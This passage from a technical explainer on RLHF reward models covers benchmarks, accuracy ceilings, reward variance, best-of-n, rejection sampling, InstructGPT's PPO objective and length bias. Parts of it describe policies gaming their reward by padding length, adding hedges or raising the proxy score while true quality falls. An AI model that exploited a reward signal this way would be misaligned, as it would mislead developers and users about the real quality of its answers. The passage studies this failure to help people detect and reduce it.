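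The percentages in the table also match those from the 48%, 12% and 40% groups of labelers, all of whom paid full attention. Putting B first was a reasonable compromise between those groups, but it is a mistake here. A developer can't tell the two cases apart from the comparisons, so the loop test can detect a problem without identifying its cause. Bad scores can also pass the test. If every labeler gives the same bonus to answers in a familiar format, all the loops can add up to zero even though the scores reward the format.

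More labels help only if attention is above zero, and they help slowly when it is low. Under Xing's model, it takes at least 21 independent labels to identify the better answer in the A and C pair with at most a 5% chance of error. Halving attention raises the minimum to 82. Most of InstructGPT's pairs had one label, although a reward model also learns from similar pairs. Giving labelers more time or better tools can therefore help more than buying extra labels. This explanation fits the Skywork project's result that search tools made human labels much more useful.

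### When the right order is enough

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* defends pairwise training by arguing that a developer who wants to select good answers needs only their order. If five answers score 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, the same answer still scores highest after the scores are doubled or cubed. Best-of-n therefore works with any scores that rank the answers to a prompt correctly, even if the preference probabilities they imply are badly wrong.

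A reward model can also rank answers correctly when labelers' choices don't follow the logistic curve, as long as labelers favour the better answer and do so more reliably as the true difference grows. Even a plain classifier that predicts whether an answer won its comparison, without seeing the other answer, can provide a usable ranking.

This defence weakens the Bradley-Terry assumptions, but it still assumes that there is one true order and that labelers' accuracy depends only on the true difference. The circle has no such order, and in the attention example labelers were right 60% of the time about one pair with a difference of 1 but 88% of the time about another pair with the same difference. The paper's formal guarantee also requires the model to agree with more than 85% of the labels. InstructGPT's reward models agreed with about 72%, so the guarantee doesn't cover data like that,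 though the ranking may still be good.

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the gaps as well. For training with a KL penalty, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the ideal final policy:

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_SFT(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A shift that applies to every answer to a prompt cancels out, but stretching the scores doesn't. Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to write career answers A and B, and consider only those two. With β = 1, the gap of 1.7 makes the trained policy write A 85% of the time. Doubling the scores raises this to 97%, exactly as halving β would. A developer who switches to a reward model with a wider range of scores has therefore weakened the KL penalty without touching its setting.

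Stretching the gaps between scores unevenly can change which behaviour training favours. Suppose a policy has an even chance of guessing a fact correctly. A hedged answer scores 1, a correct guess 3 and a wrong guess −2. Guessing averages 0.5, so hedging scores higher. If a correct guess scores 5 instead, the ranking of the three answers is the same, but guessing averages 1.5 and the policy learns to guess.

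### Why unanimous labels stretch the gaps

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the gap between two responses' scores, which is least trustworthy where labelers agree most. If 70% of labelers choose A over B, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85, because widening the gap further raises the loss on the 30% who disagree by more than it lowers the loss on the rest. If everyone chooses A, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so the gap keeps growing for as long as training lasts.

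When labelers all prefer the same answer in a pair, training keeps widening the gap between the two answers' reward scores. If the scores could move freely, each tenfold increase in the number of updates would add about 2.3 to the gap, so its size would reflect how long the developer trained the model. The gap can't show whether the losing answer contained a typo or recommended a dangerous dose, since labelers may be unanimous in both cases.

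A pair with only one label always looks unanimous. The gap between its two scores stays limited because the same network scores many similar pairs, some with the opposite label. This limit is weakest on clear-cut questions, where the labels rarely conflict.

Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on the squared scores, which guarantees a single finite solution. Zhao describes another remedy, used in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, which sets a target gap and penalises any deviation from it. Either remedy stops the gap from growing, but the developer's choice of penalty or target then determines its size on unanimous pairs. To make the gap reflect how serious a mistake is, the developer has to collect that information from labelers, for example as ratings or preference strengths.

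## Checking a reward model before using it

A reward model's scores have no natural unit, so a developer can't judge the model by looking at them. The standard check is to measure accuracy, which is how often the model gives the chosen completion the higher score on comparisons it didn't train on. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's prompts by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and the test data. A customer's prompts tend to resemble each other, so a model trained on some of them would have an unfair advantage when tested on the rest.

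A reward model can also learn the habits of particular labelers. The five-group test described earlier checks for this. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers in the training groups and 69.6% for the group left out, a drop of about 2.8 points.

Both figures look low until one works out how high they could go. Labelers disagree, and a model that gives each answer a fixed score can't match two people who choose differently. Suppose a share *p* of labelers prefer the more popular answer in a pair, so that *p* is at least 0.5. The best a reward model can do is score that answer higher, which matches a randomly chosen labeler with probability *p*. Two labelers who judge the pair independently agree with probability

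*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

The ceiling on accuracy is the average of *p* over all pairs. OpenAI measured only the average of *a*, which was 0.726, so we can calculate a range for the ceiling but not its exact value.

For the lower bound, note that 1 − *p* is never larger than *p*. Replacing one factor of (1 − *p*) by *p* therefore gives

*a* ≤ *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*.

The average of *p* is then at least the average of *a*, which is 72.6%. The ceiling is exactly 72.6% if labelers are unanimous on 45.2% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 54.8%, since 0.452 + 0.548/2 = 0.726.

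For the upper bound, solve the first equation for *p*:

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

This curve flattens as *a* grows, so a mix of easy and hard pairs has a lower average *p* than a set of pairs that all have the average *a*. The ceiling is therefore at most (1 + √0.452)/2, or 83.6%, which it reaches if every pair splits the labelers 83.6 to 16.4.

InstructGPT's 72.4% accuracy could thus be almost the best possible or 11 points below it, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. The 1.5-point uncertainty in the agreement rate widens the range of possible ceilings to between 71.1% and 84.7%. A developer can narrow this range by collecting about ten labels on each of a few hundred pairs. The ceiling is near the bottom of the range if many pairs split five to five and the rest are unanimous, and near the top if most split about eight to two. An accuracy well above the range would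 be a reason to check whether test data leaked into training.

### How the public benchmarks build their pairs

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) estimate in *RewardBench* that reward models can reach at most 60 to 70% accuracy on older preference test sets, because annotators disagree. They built RewardBench from pairs in which one answer is better for a reason people can check, so a good reward model should get every pair right. Some pairs compare working code with buggy code, or a refusal with a dangerous reply. Others compare a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's with the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca's.

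When the two answers in a test pair come from models of unequal ability, a reward model can use style to pick the better one, just as it can in training data. Some of RewardBench's math pairs have a similar flaw. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the preferred answers often put the final result in a typeset box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model can get these pairs right without checking any mathematics.

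In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write both answers in about 79% of the pairs, so that a reward model could rely less on style to tell them apart. The other pairs answer harmful requests, with a refusal written by GPT-4o and a harmful reply written by an uncensored Llama model. For chat questions, they got GPT-4o to add a factual error to a correct answer. For math and code, they sampled answers until they had a right one and a wrong one. In one example, an answer about Schrödinger's cat correctly mentions quantum superposition, and a copy says "entanglement" instead. A public reward model scored the correct answer 4.48, the wrong copy 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

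Each RM-Bench answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy covers the three comparisons where both answers have the same style, "easy" accuracy the three where the correct answer has a more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy the three where the wrong answer has a more elaborate style.

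*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) applies the single-source idea to difficult questions. The researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers to exam, reasoning, math and programming problems with known solutions, and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. They used a second language model to help discard answers marked wrong only because of their format. This left 350 pairs, which are likely to be harder for GPT-4o itself than for other judges. With so few pairs, a score of 70% accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

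*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) changed both the format and the content. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If a model scored the correct answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would succeed on 0.9³, or 73%, of such prompts. About 70% of the prompts are real user requests that hadn't appeared in other tests. The method of checking answers depends on the subject. A program checks whether answers follow instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and a factual answer gets a label only if two language models agree on its accuracy.

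RewardBench 2 also has 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. For full marks, the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one must also be larger than the spread of scores among the right answers.

### Models that tie on one test and separate on another

Wu and colleagues collected the table's scores for three of the tests, and the RewardBench 2 scores come from Malik and colleagues. The five models are all scalar reward models, and each one's name includes the model it started from and its size in billions of parameters.

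| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 70.2 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 71.1 | 64.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 70.0 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 69.3 |

The five reward models score within 1.7 points of each other on RewardBench, with the two smallest in last place. On RM-Bench, those two lead the other three by at least 7.8 points. RewardBench is close to saturation, so it can still be used to identify a bad reward model but doesn't help much in choosing between good ones.

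Reward models' scores on RM-Bench differ mostly on its hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reprints results in which the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 88.9 on easy comparisons but 42.1 on hard ones, which is below chance. The newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 91.9 and 70.1.

An average score can hide a weakness in an area the developer cares about. The best model in Malik and colleagues' list, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 based on Llama 3.1, averaged 84.1 on RewardBench 2. It scored 98.4 at rejecting off-topic answers but only 66.3 at checking precise instructions.

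Publications sometimes report different scores for the same model on the same test. Wu and colleagues list Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 at 72.1 on RM-Bench, while *Patterning in Practice* lists it at 64.7. Neither source explains the difference, though a formatting error like those described earlier could cause one of that size. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) also warns that the RM-Bench scores of its pairwise judge, a language model that reads both answers together before choosing, are not directly comparable with those of scalar models. A developer choosing between two reward models should run both through the same code.

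### Whether a good benchmark score leads to a good policy

Malik and colleagues tested this for both main uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, they sampled 16 completions per prompt from one policy on seven sets of tasks, including math, coding and factual questions, and had each of 113 reward models pick the best completion. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

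The relationship between benchmark scores and results was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same initial policy using PPO with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Several of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from a different version of Llama than the policy had, or had been trained on prompts unlike those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend using a top reward model's recipe to train a new one from one's own starting model, rather than downloading the finished network.

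Other evidence from reinforcement learning supports this. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models of the time, higher RewardBench scores went with worse trained policies. RM-Bench did better than RewardBench in a test by its creators, Liu, Yao and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.55 against 0.21, but the test used only four reward models and neither correlation was statistically significant. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks that test whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. The best had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results.

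*R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models that write out their judgements and had similar scores on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. Performance on outside tests kept improving in one run but collapsed in the other.

### Accurate scores that barely vary

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. If the reward model gives all the policy's completions almost the same score, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the order is correct.

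Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem about reward variance, the variance of the scores of completions that the policy itself samples for a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two random completions. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

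The bound holds for both the gold reward and the learned score. It uses the variance at the start of training and does not show factors such as the KL penalty and the maximum completion length.

For example, one reward model might score four completions 2, 1, 0 and −1, and another might score them 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01. Both have the same accuracy, but the second has a ten-thousandth of the variance, which makes its minimum training time about 21.5 times as long. If the second model's scores were small for every kind of text, multiplying them by 100 would solve the problem. The problem is harder to fix when a reward model separates other models' completions widely but gives this policy's completions nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing variances.

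They also prove that training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast if it scores a single good completion much higher than everything else. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible completion, so it shows that accuracy isn't sufficient but not how often the problem arises in real training.

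Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a large public reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on its choices, varying the share of prompts whose comparison came from the policy's own completions. The other comparisons came from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with little variance by compressing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order.

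| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy comparisons | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

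A 2.8-billion-parameter policy was then trained on each reward. The policy improved much more slowly with the compressed gold reward than with the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned models even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. That advantage was temporary, because with longer training the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall.

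After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's completions and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy does harm, because there were only a handful of reward models and one was a perfectly accurate model built to train the policy slowly.

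The two accuracy columns matter more for everyday practice. Among the five learned models, the one trained with no on-policy comparisons is the most accurate on UltraFeedback's completions, at 76.2%, and the least accurate on the policy's own, at 58.7%. A benchmark made of other models' answers would have ranked it first, but Razin and colleagues found that models with this pattern of accuracy trained the policy poorly and tended to raise the proxy reward while lowering the gold reward.

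High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, one based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was inaccurate, scoring 65.4 on RewardBench, and the gold reward did not rise to match. The best reward model depended on the policy.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adjusts ranking accuracy by giving less weight to mistakes that do little harm during reinforcement learning. The adjusted measure usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

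### Different scores for equally good answers

Reward variance also fails to distinguish useful differences from arbitrary ones. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah won the men's doubles, so either name is a full answer. An early Skywork reward model scored Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, while Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, scored −18.8.

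They call this fault oversensitivity. Most accuracy tests can't detect it, because every test pair has one right answer and one wrong one. But a policy trained on these scores will learn to prefer whatever distinguishes one good answer from another, and that may be a feature nobody wanted to reward. Viswanathan and colleagues replace accuracy with two measures:

- **Discriminative ability** is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than a chosen tolerance.
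- **Specificity** is the probability that two equally good answers have scores within that tolerance.

With a tolerance of 3 points, the Skywork model's discriminative ability on the Wimbledon answers is 83.3% and its specificity is 25%.

Their remedy is to group answers with similar scores and give every answer in a group the same reward. This requires no retraining, but it needs an estimate of how uncertain each score is, which they get from Monte Carlo dropout. They run the reward model on each answer four times, randomly switching off 2% of the values inside the network each time, and measure how much the score varies. They then calculate the probability that two answers' scores differ by less than a set limit. Suppose two answers score 2.0 and 1.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the limit is 2. The probability is about 96%, so with a threshold of 80% they can share a group.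 The lowest group gets the lowest whole-number reward, the next group gets one more, and so on.

On RewardBench 2's prompts with several right answers, grouping had these effects:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, before and after | Specificity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 |
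| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 |

The average of the two measures rose for all four models. The benchmark's own score for these prompts fell for all four, from 67.7 to 45.1 for GRM, because grouping sometimes put a right and a wrong answer together. Whether grouping is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does in training.

Viswanathan and colleagues also tested this, using a reward model trained on a mixture in which 80% of the comparisons rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores filled its answers with hedges and got worse at following instructions. Grouping reduced the hedging and preserved more of the policy's ability to follow instructions.

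They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each of the four public reward models, at two strengths of KL penalty, and tested it on instructions and two sets of math problems. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they count the other 14 as unchanged. This is a loose standard with three runs per setting. They count a fall from 51.6 to 33.4 on a math test as unchanged because a single failed run widened the spread. Grouping added about 15% to the training time. It seems worth trying when a policy starts to exploit small differences in score, but the experiments cover only one policy model and one training algorithm.

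### A checklist in order of cost

1. **Check the plumbing.** Score a few obvious pairs, alone and in a batch, with the same chat template as in training. This takes minutes and catches reversed signs and padding errors.
2. **Measure accuracy on held-out comparisons.** Separate the test data by user, and by labeler if possible. Compare the result with the ceiling that labeler agreement allows.
3. **Run public benchmarks.** Use RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench to reject weak models, and read the scores for the relevant subjects before the average. Tests for specific biases, such as a preference for length, fit in here.
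4. **Score the policy's own completions.** Sample 8 to 16 for each of a few hundred prompts and look for prompts on which the scores hardly vary. Add a dozen prompts with several equally good answers, and see how far apart those answers score. Viswanathan and colleagues chose their grouping settings with only 13 such prompts.
5. **Label pairs of the policy's completions.** With 400 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the budget covers only one new set of labels, it should go here, since these are the completions that the reward model will have to rank.
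6. **Try the scores on a small scale.** Have people, or a program that can check the answers, compare best-of-n picks with ordinary completions. Before a full reinforcement learning run, do a short one and track an independent measure of quality alongside the reward.

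## Using the scores to select and train outputs

A reward model that passes these checks can pick answers to show users, pick examples for further supervised training, or supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Each use takes more work than the one before.

### Picking the best of n

For the career prompt, best-of-n with *n* = 16 means sampling sixteen answers from the SFT model and showing the user only the highest-scoring one.

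If one more ordinary answer is added to the sixteen, each of the 17 is equally likely to score highest, so the selected answer beats the new one with probability 16/17, or 94%. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that *n*/(*n* + 1) is the maximum win rate for best-of-*n*, since tied scores lower it. This rate counts how often the selected answer scores higher under the reward model, and people will prefer that answer less often.

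Selection changes the distribution of answers, so it has a KL divergence from the SFT model even though no weights change. Let *u* be the share of the SFT model's completions that score below a given one. Best-of-n makes that completion *n* · *u*^(*n*−1) times as likely as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected completions. The average of log *u* for the best of *n* is −1/*n*, which gives the usual formula:

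KL = log *n* + (*n* − 1)(−1/*n*) = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The last column below assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution.

| *n* | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate by the model's own score | Average score gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 2.34 |

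Each fourfold increase in sampling buys a smaller gain than the one before.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Suppose a model has two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-16 almost always returns the good one, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence is about log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the most it can reach at any *n*. The formula gives 1.84. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same completion twice, because the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1) times the probability of the most likely completion. That condition holds for a page of career advice but not for a one-word answer to a factual question.

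The drawback is the extra computation at run time. With *n* = 16, a 300-token answer takes 4,800 generated tokens and sixteen passes through the reward model. The completions can be sampled in parallel, but the user can't see the first word until all sixteen are finished and scored. After about 17,000 answers, a best-of-16 service has discarded as many completions as InstructGPT's entire reinforcement learning run sampled. Training also takes computation for the updates, so best-of-16 needs more answers than that before it has used more computation than training, but a busy chatbot would soon reach that point. Lambert notes that companies use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, where customers pay for the extra computation.

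Best-of-n is still a good preview of what training might achieve. When Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward, labelers judged the policies' summaries to be similar in quality.

### Fine-tuning on the selected answers

Developers can use the scores to choose training data, a method usually called rejection sampling. The program samples several completions for each of many prompts, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tunes the model on them with the same loss as for human demonstrations. The extra sampling happens only during training, and the finished model writes one answer per request. According to Lambert, successful versions have sampled 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt, usually at temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 so that the completions differ.

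The program can keep the best completion for each prompt or the highest-scoring completions overall. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four completions each, the five highest scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. Two of them belong to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best completion scored 0.6. Because pairwise training gives scores for different prompts different zero points, that completion may have been excluded for a reason unrelated to its quality. Choosing the best completion for each prompt avoids this problem.

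*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a typical loop. Each round generates 32 completions for each of 2,048 prompts, about 65,000 in total, and fine-tunes the current model on the highest-scoring completion for each prompt. The rounds continue until the reward levels off. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that Meta used only this kind of training for the early versions of its chat model and later ran PPO on top of the result. Meta sampled only from its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on the same selected completions. It also suggests estimating the possible gain from the difference between the best and median scores among the samples. A developer can measure this difference before training, though the estimated gain is only in the reward model's score.

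Rejection sampling doesn't require a learned reward. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek used it to build a set of about 800,000 examples for R1, roughly three quarters of which were reasoning problems.

Rejection sampling discards some of the reward model's information. The losing completions contribute nothing to the loss, so the model never learns directly what to avoid, and a narrow winner counts as much as a clear one. Some of the improvement may also come from the additional fine-tuning rather than the scores. Lambert's exercises control for this by training a second model on randomly chosen completions to the same prompts. If the model trained on the high scorers does no better than this one, the reward model isn't helping.

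### The InstructGPT objective

Reinforcement learning uses low scores as well as high ones, and it samples from the policy as the policy changes. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − β · log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_SFT(*y* | *x*))] + γ · E[log π(*z*)].

The first average is over customers' prompts *x* and the policy's completions *y*, and the second is over passages *z* from GPT-3's original training text.

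The term *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score. The next term, with β = 0.02, penalises the policy for giving its completion a higher probability than the SFT model would. This penalty is meant to keep completions close to text that the reward model has seen and, according to Stiennon and colleagues, to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering. Labelers rated InstructGPT highest with β around 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly at both 0 and 2. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still used such a penalty in 2026. It is less certain that the penalty prevents overoptimisation, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that it acted much like stopping the run early.

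The last term, with γ = 27.8, rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. OpenAI added it because training on the score alone made the models worse at other tasks. These are results for the 175-billion-parameter models without worked examples in the prompt, and higher is better in every row:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO without the pretraining term | PPO with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
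| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The pretraining term recovered most of the loss on reading comprehension and translation, but very little on DROP, where the SFT model had already done badly. OpenAI also tried strengthening the KL penalty instead, raising β on the 1.3-billion-parameter model as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, but the losses on SQuAD and DROP remained and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, few of which resemble the tests.

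The remedy doubled the training time because OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every sampled completion. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the models trained with the pretraining term.

### One completion, token by token

Suppose the policy answers the career prompt with completion A, which is 120 tokens long and scores 1.3. The policy gives the whole completion a log-probability of −96, and the SFT model gives it −111. The log of the probability ratio is −96 − (−111) = 15 nats, so the penalty is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and the total reward is 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0.

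A ratio of 15 nats means that the policy is over three million times as likely as the SFT model to write exactly this answer, which takes an average increase of only 13% in each token's probability. If another completion scores 1.5 with a ratio of 30 nats, its total is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, so A has the higher total despite its lower score. At β = 0.02, one extra point of score offsets a ratio of 50 nats. If the policy is less likely than the SFT model to write a completion, the penalty becomes a small bonus, but its average over the policy's completions is never negative.

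A completion's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the program can apply the penalty one token at a time. For A, the penalty averages 0.0025 per token. The program adds the score only at the end token. InstructGPT's training doesn't discount later rewards, so the final 1.3 counts in full toward the first token.

That leaves the problem of which tokens deserve the credit. If PPO simply raised the probability of everything in a high-scoring answer, it would reinforce A's weak opening sentence along with its good ideas. The value function reduces this problem. Suppose that halfway through A, with half the penalty already charged, it predicts that a reward of 0.9 is still to come. The actual remainder is 1.3 − 0.15 = 1.15, so the answer turned out 0.25 better than expected, and PPO makes the next token more probable. If the prediction had been 1.4, PPO would have made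 the same token less probable, even though the answer scored well. (This is the simplest version of the calculation. InstructGPT's uses a method called generalised advantage estimation, which can also draw on the value function's predictions at later tokens.)

The value function started as a copy of the reward model, which also kept it separate from the policy. Stiennon and colleagues had found that updates to a shared network can damage the pretrained policy early in training.

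PPO limits each update with a clip ratio, which InstructGPT set to 0.2. If a token had probability 0.30 when the policy sampled it and the result was better than expected, the batch stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 0.36. This limit is relative to the policy that generated the batch, while the KL penalty is relative to the SFT model, so clipping alone doesn't prevent many small updates from moving the policy far from the SFT model. InstructGPT split each batch of 512 completions into eight parts and used each part for one update. The run took 500 batches, or about 4,000 updates, and used each prompt about eight times.

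This training requires four networks: the policy, a frozen copy of the initial policy used to compute the penalty, the reward model and the value function. For the largest InstructGPT, the policy and its frozen copy had 175 billion parameters each, and the reward model and value function had 6 billion each. Training it took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second), compared with 4.9 for the SFT model and 3,640 for GPT-3.

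### What InstructGPT gained from it

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. GPT-3 did better when its prompt began with worked examples, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger.

The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results didn't change significantly. Labelers who had produced none of the training data gave preferences similar to those of the labelers who had.

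Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 overstates the reward model's contribution, because InstructGPT had also learned from human demonstrations. The 175-billion-parameter SFT model is a fairer baseline, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to it 73.4 ± 2% of the time. Training with a reward model learned from pairwise preferences therefore added a good deal to what imitation had achieved. The pretraining term doesn't explain the improvement, since leaving it out had little effect on labelers' preferences.

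The 73.4% still doesn't measure only the reward model's contribution. OpenAI used reward-model scores to choose the final SFT model, so the baseline had already benefited a little from them. InstructGPT also started from a different SFT model, trained for two passes over the demonstrations instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in. OpenAI reports that the choice of starting model had little effect on the final result, so this difference probably matters less.

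More importantly, the experiment didn't test spending the budget for ranking 33,000 prompts on more demonstrations instead, so it doesn't show whether comparisons were the better use of the money. It also doesn't separate the effect of the reward model from that of PPO. Best-of-n sampling from the SFT baseline, using the same reward model, would have shown how much selecting outputs by score could improve results without reinforcement learning. A gain from comparisons also doesn't prove that a separate reward model was necessary, since methods such as DPO train the policy on comparisons directly.

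## When the reward model scores length, tone or style instead of quality

A policy can get a higher score without writing a better answer if the reward model has learned to score a feature that usually accompanies quality. Answer length is the best-studied example.

### How a side feature gets into the score

Training on the pairwise loss strengthens any feature that predicts which answer won. Suppose the longer answer won 60 of 100 comparisons, and the network can so far detect only which answer is longer. The two answers in each pair start with equal scores, so every pair pushes with a strength of 0.5. Sixty pairs push the longer answer's score up and forty push it down, for a net push of 10 upward. The pushes balance when the longer answer's score is 0.41 higher than the shorter one's, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. People may have picked the longer answers because they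 contained more useful ideas, but the loss would be the same if they had picked them for their length.

Even if usefulness alone explains the labels, the reward model relies on length wherever it measures usefulness poorly, because length is easier to compute and longer answers in the labeled data tend to be more useful. This does little harm on those answers. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy can add words without adding ideas, and the reward model will still raise its score.

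### A reward for length alone

RLHF makes answers longer, and Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced most of this increase to the reward model. Researchers had known about the increase for years but had mostly treated it as a side effect of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets: human-labeled answers to general questions (WebGPT), Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and synthetic dialogues (RLCD).

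They also replaced the learned reward with a formula, 1 − |length/*L* − 1|, where *L* is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer gets 0.5 and a 156-token answer gets 1, whatever they contain.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
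| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

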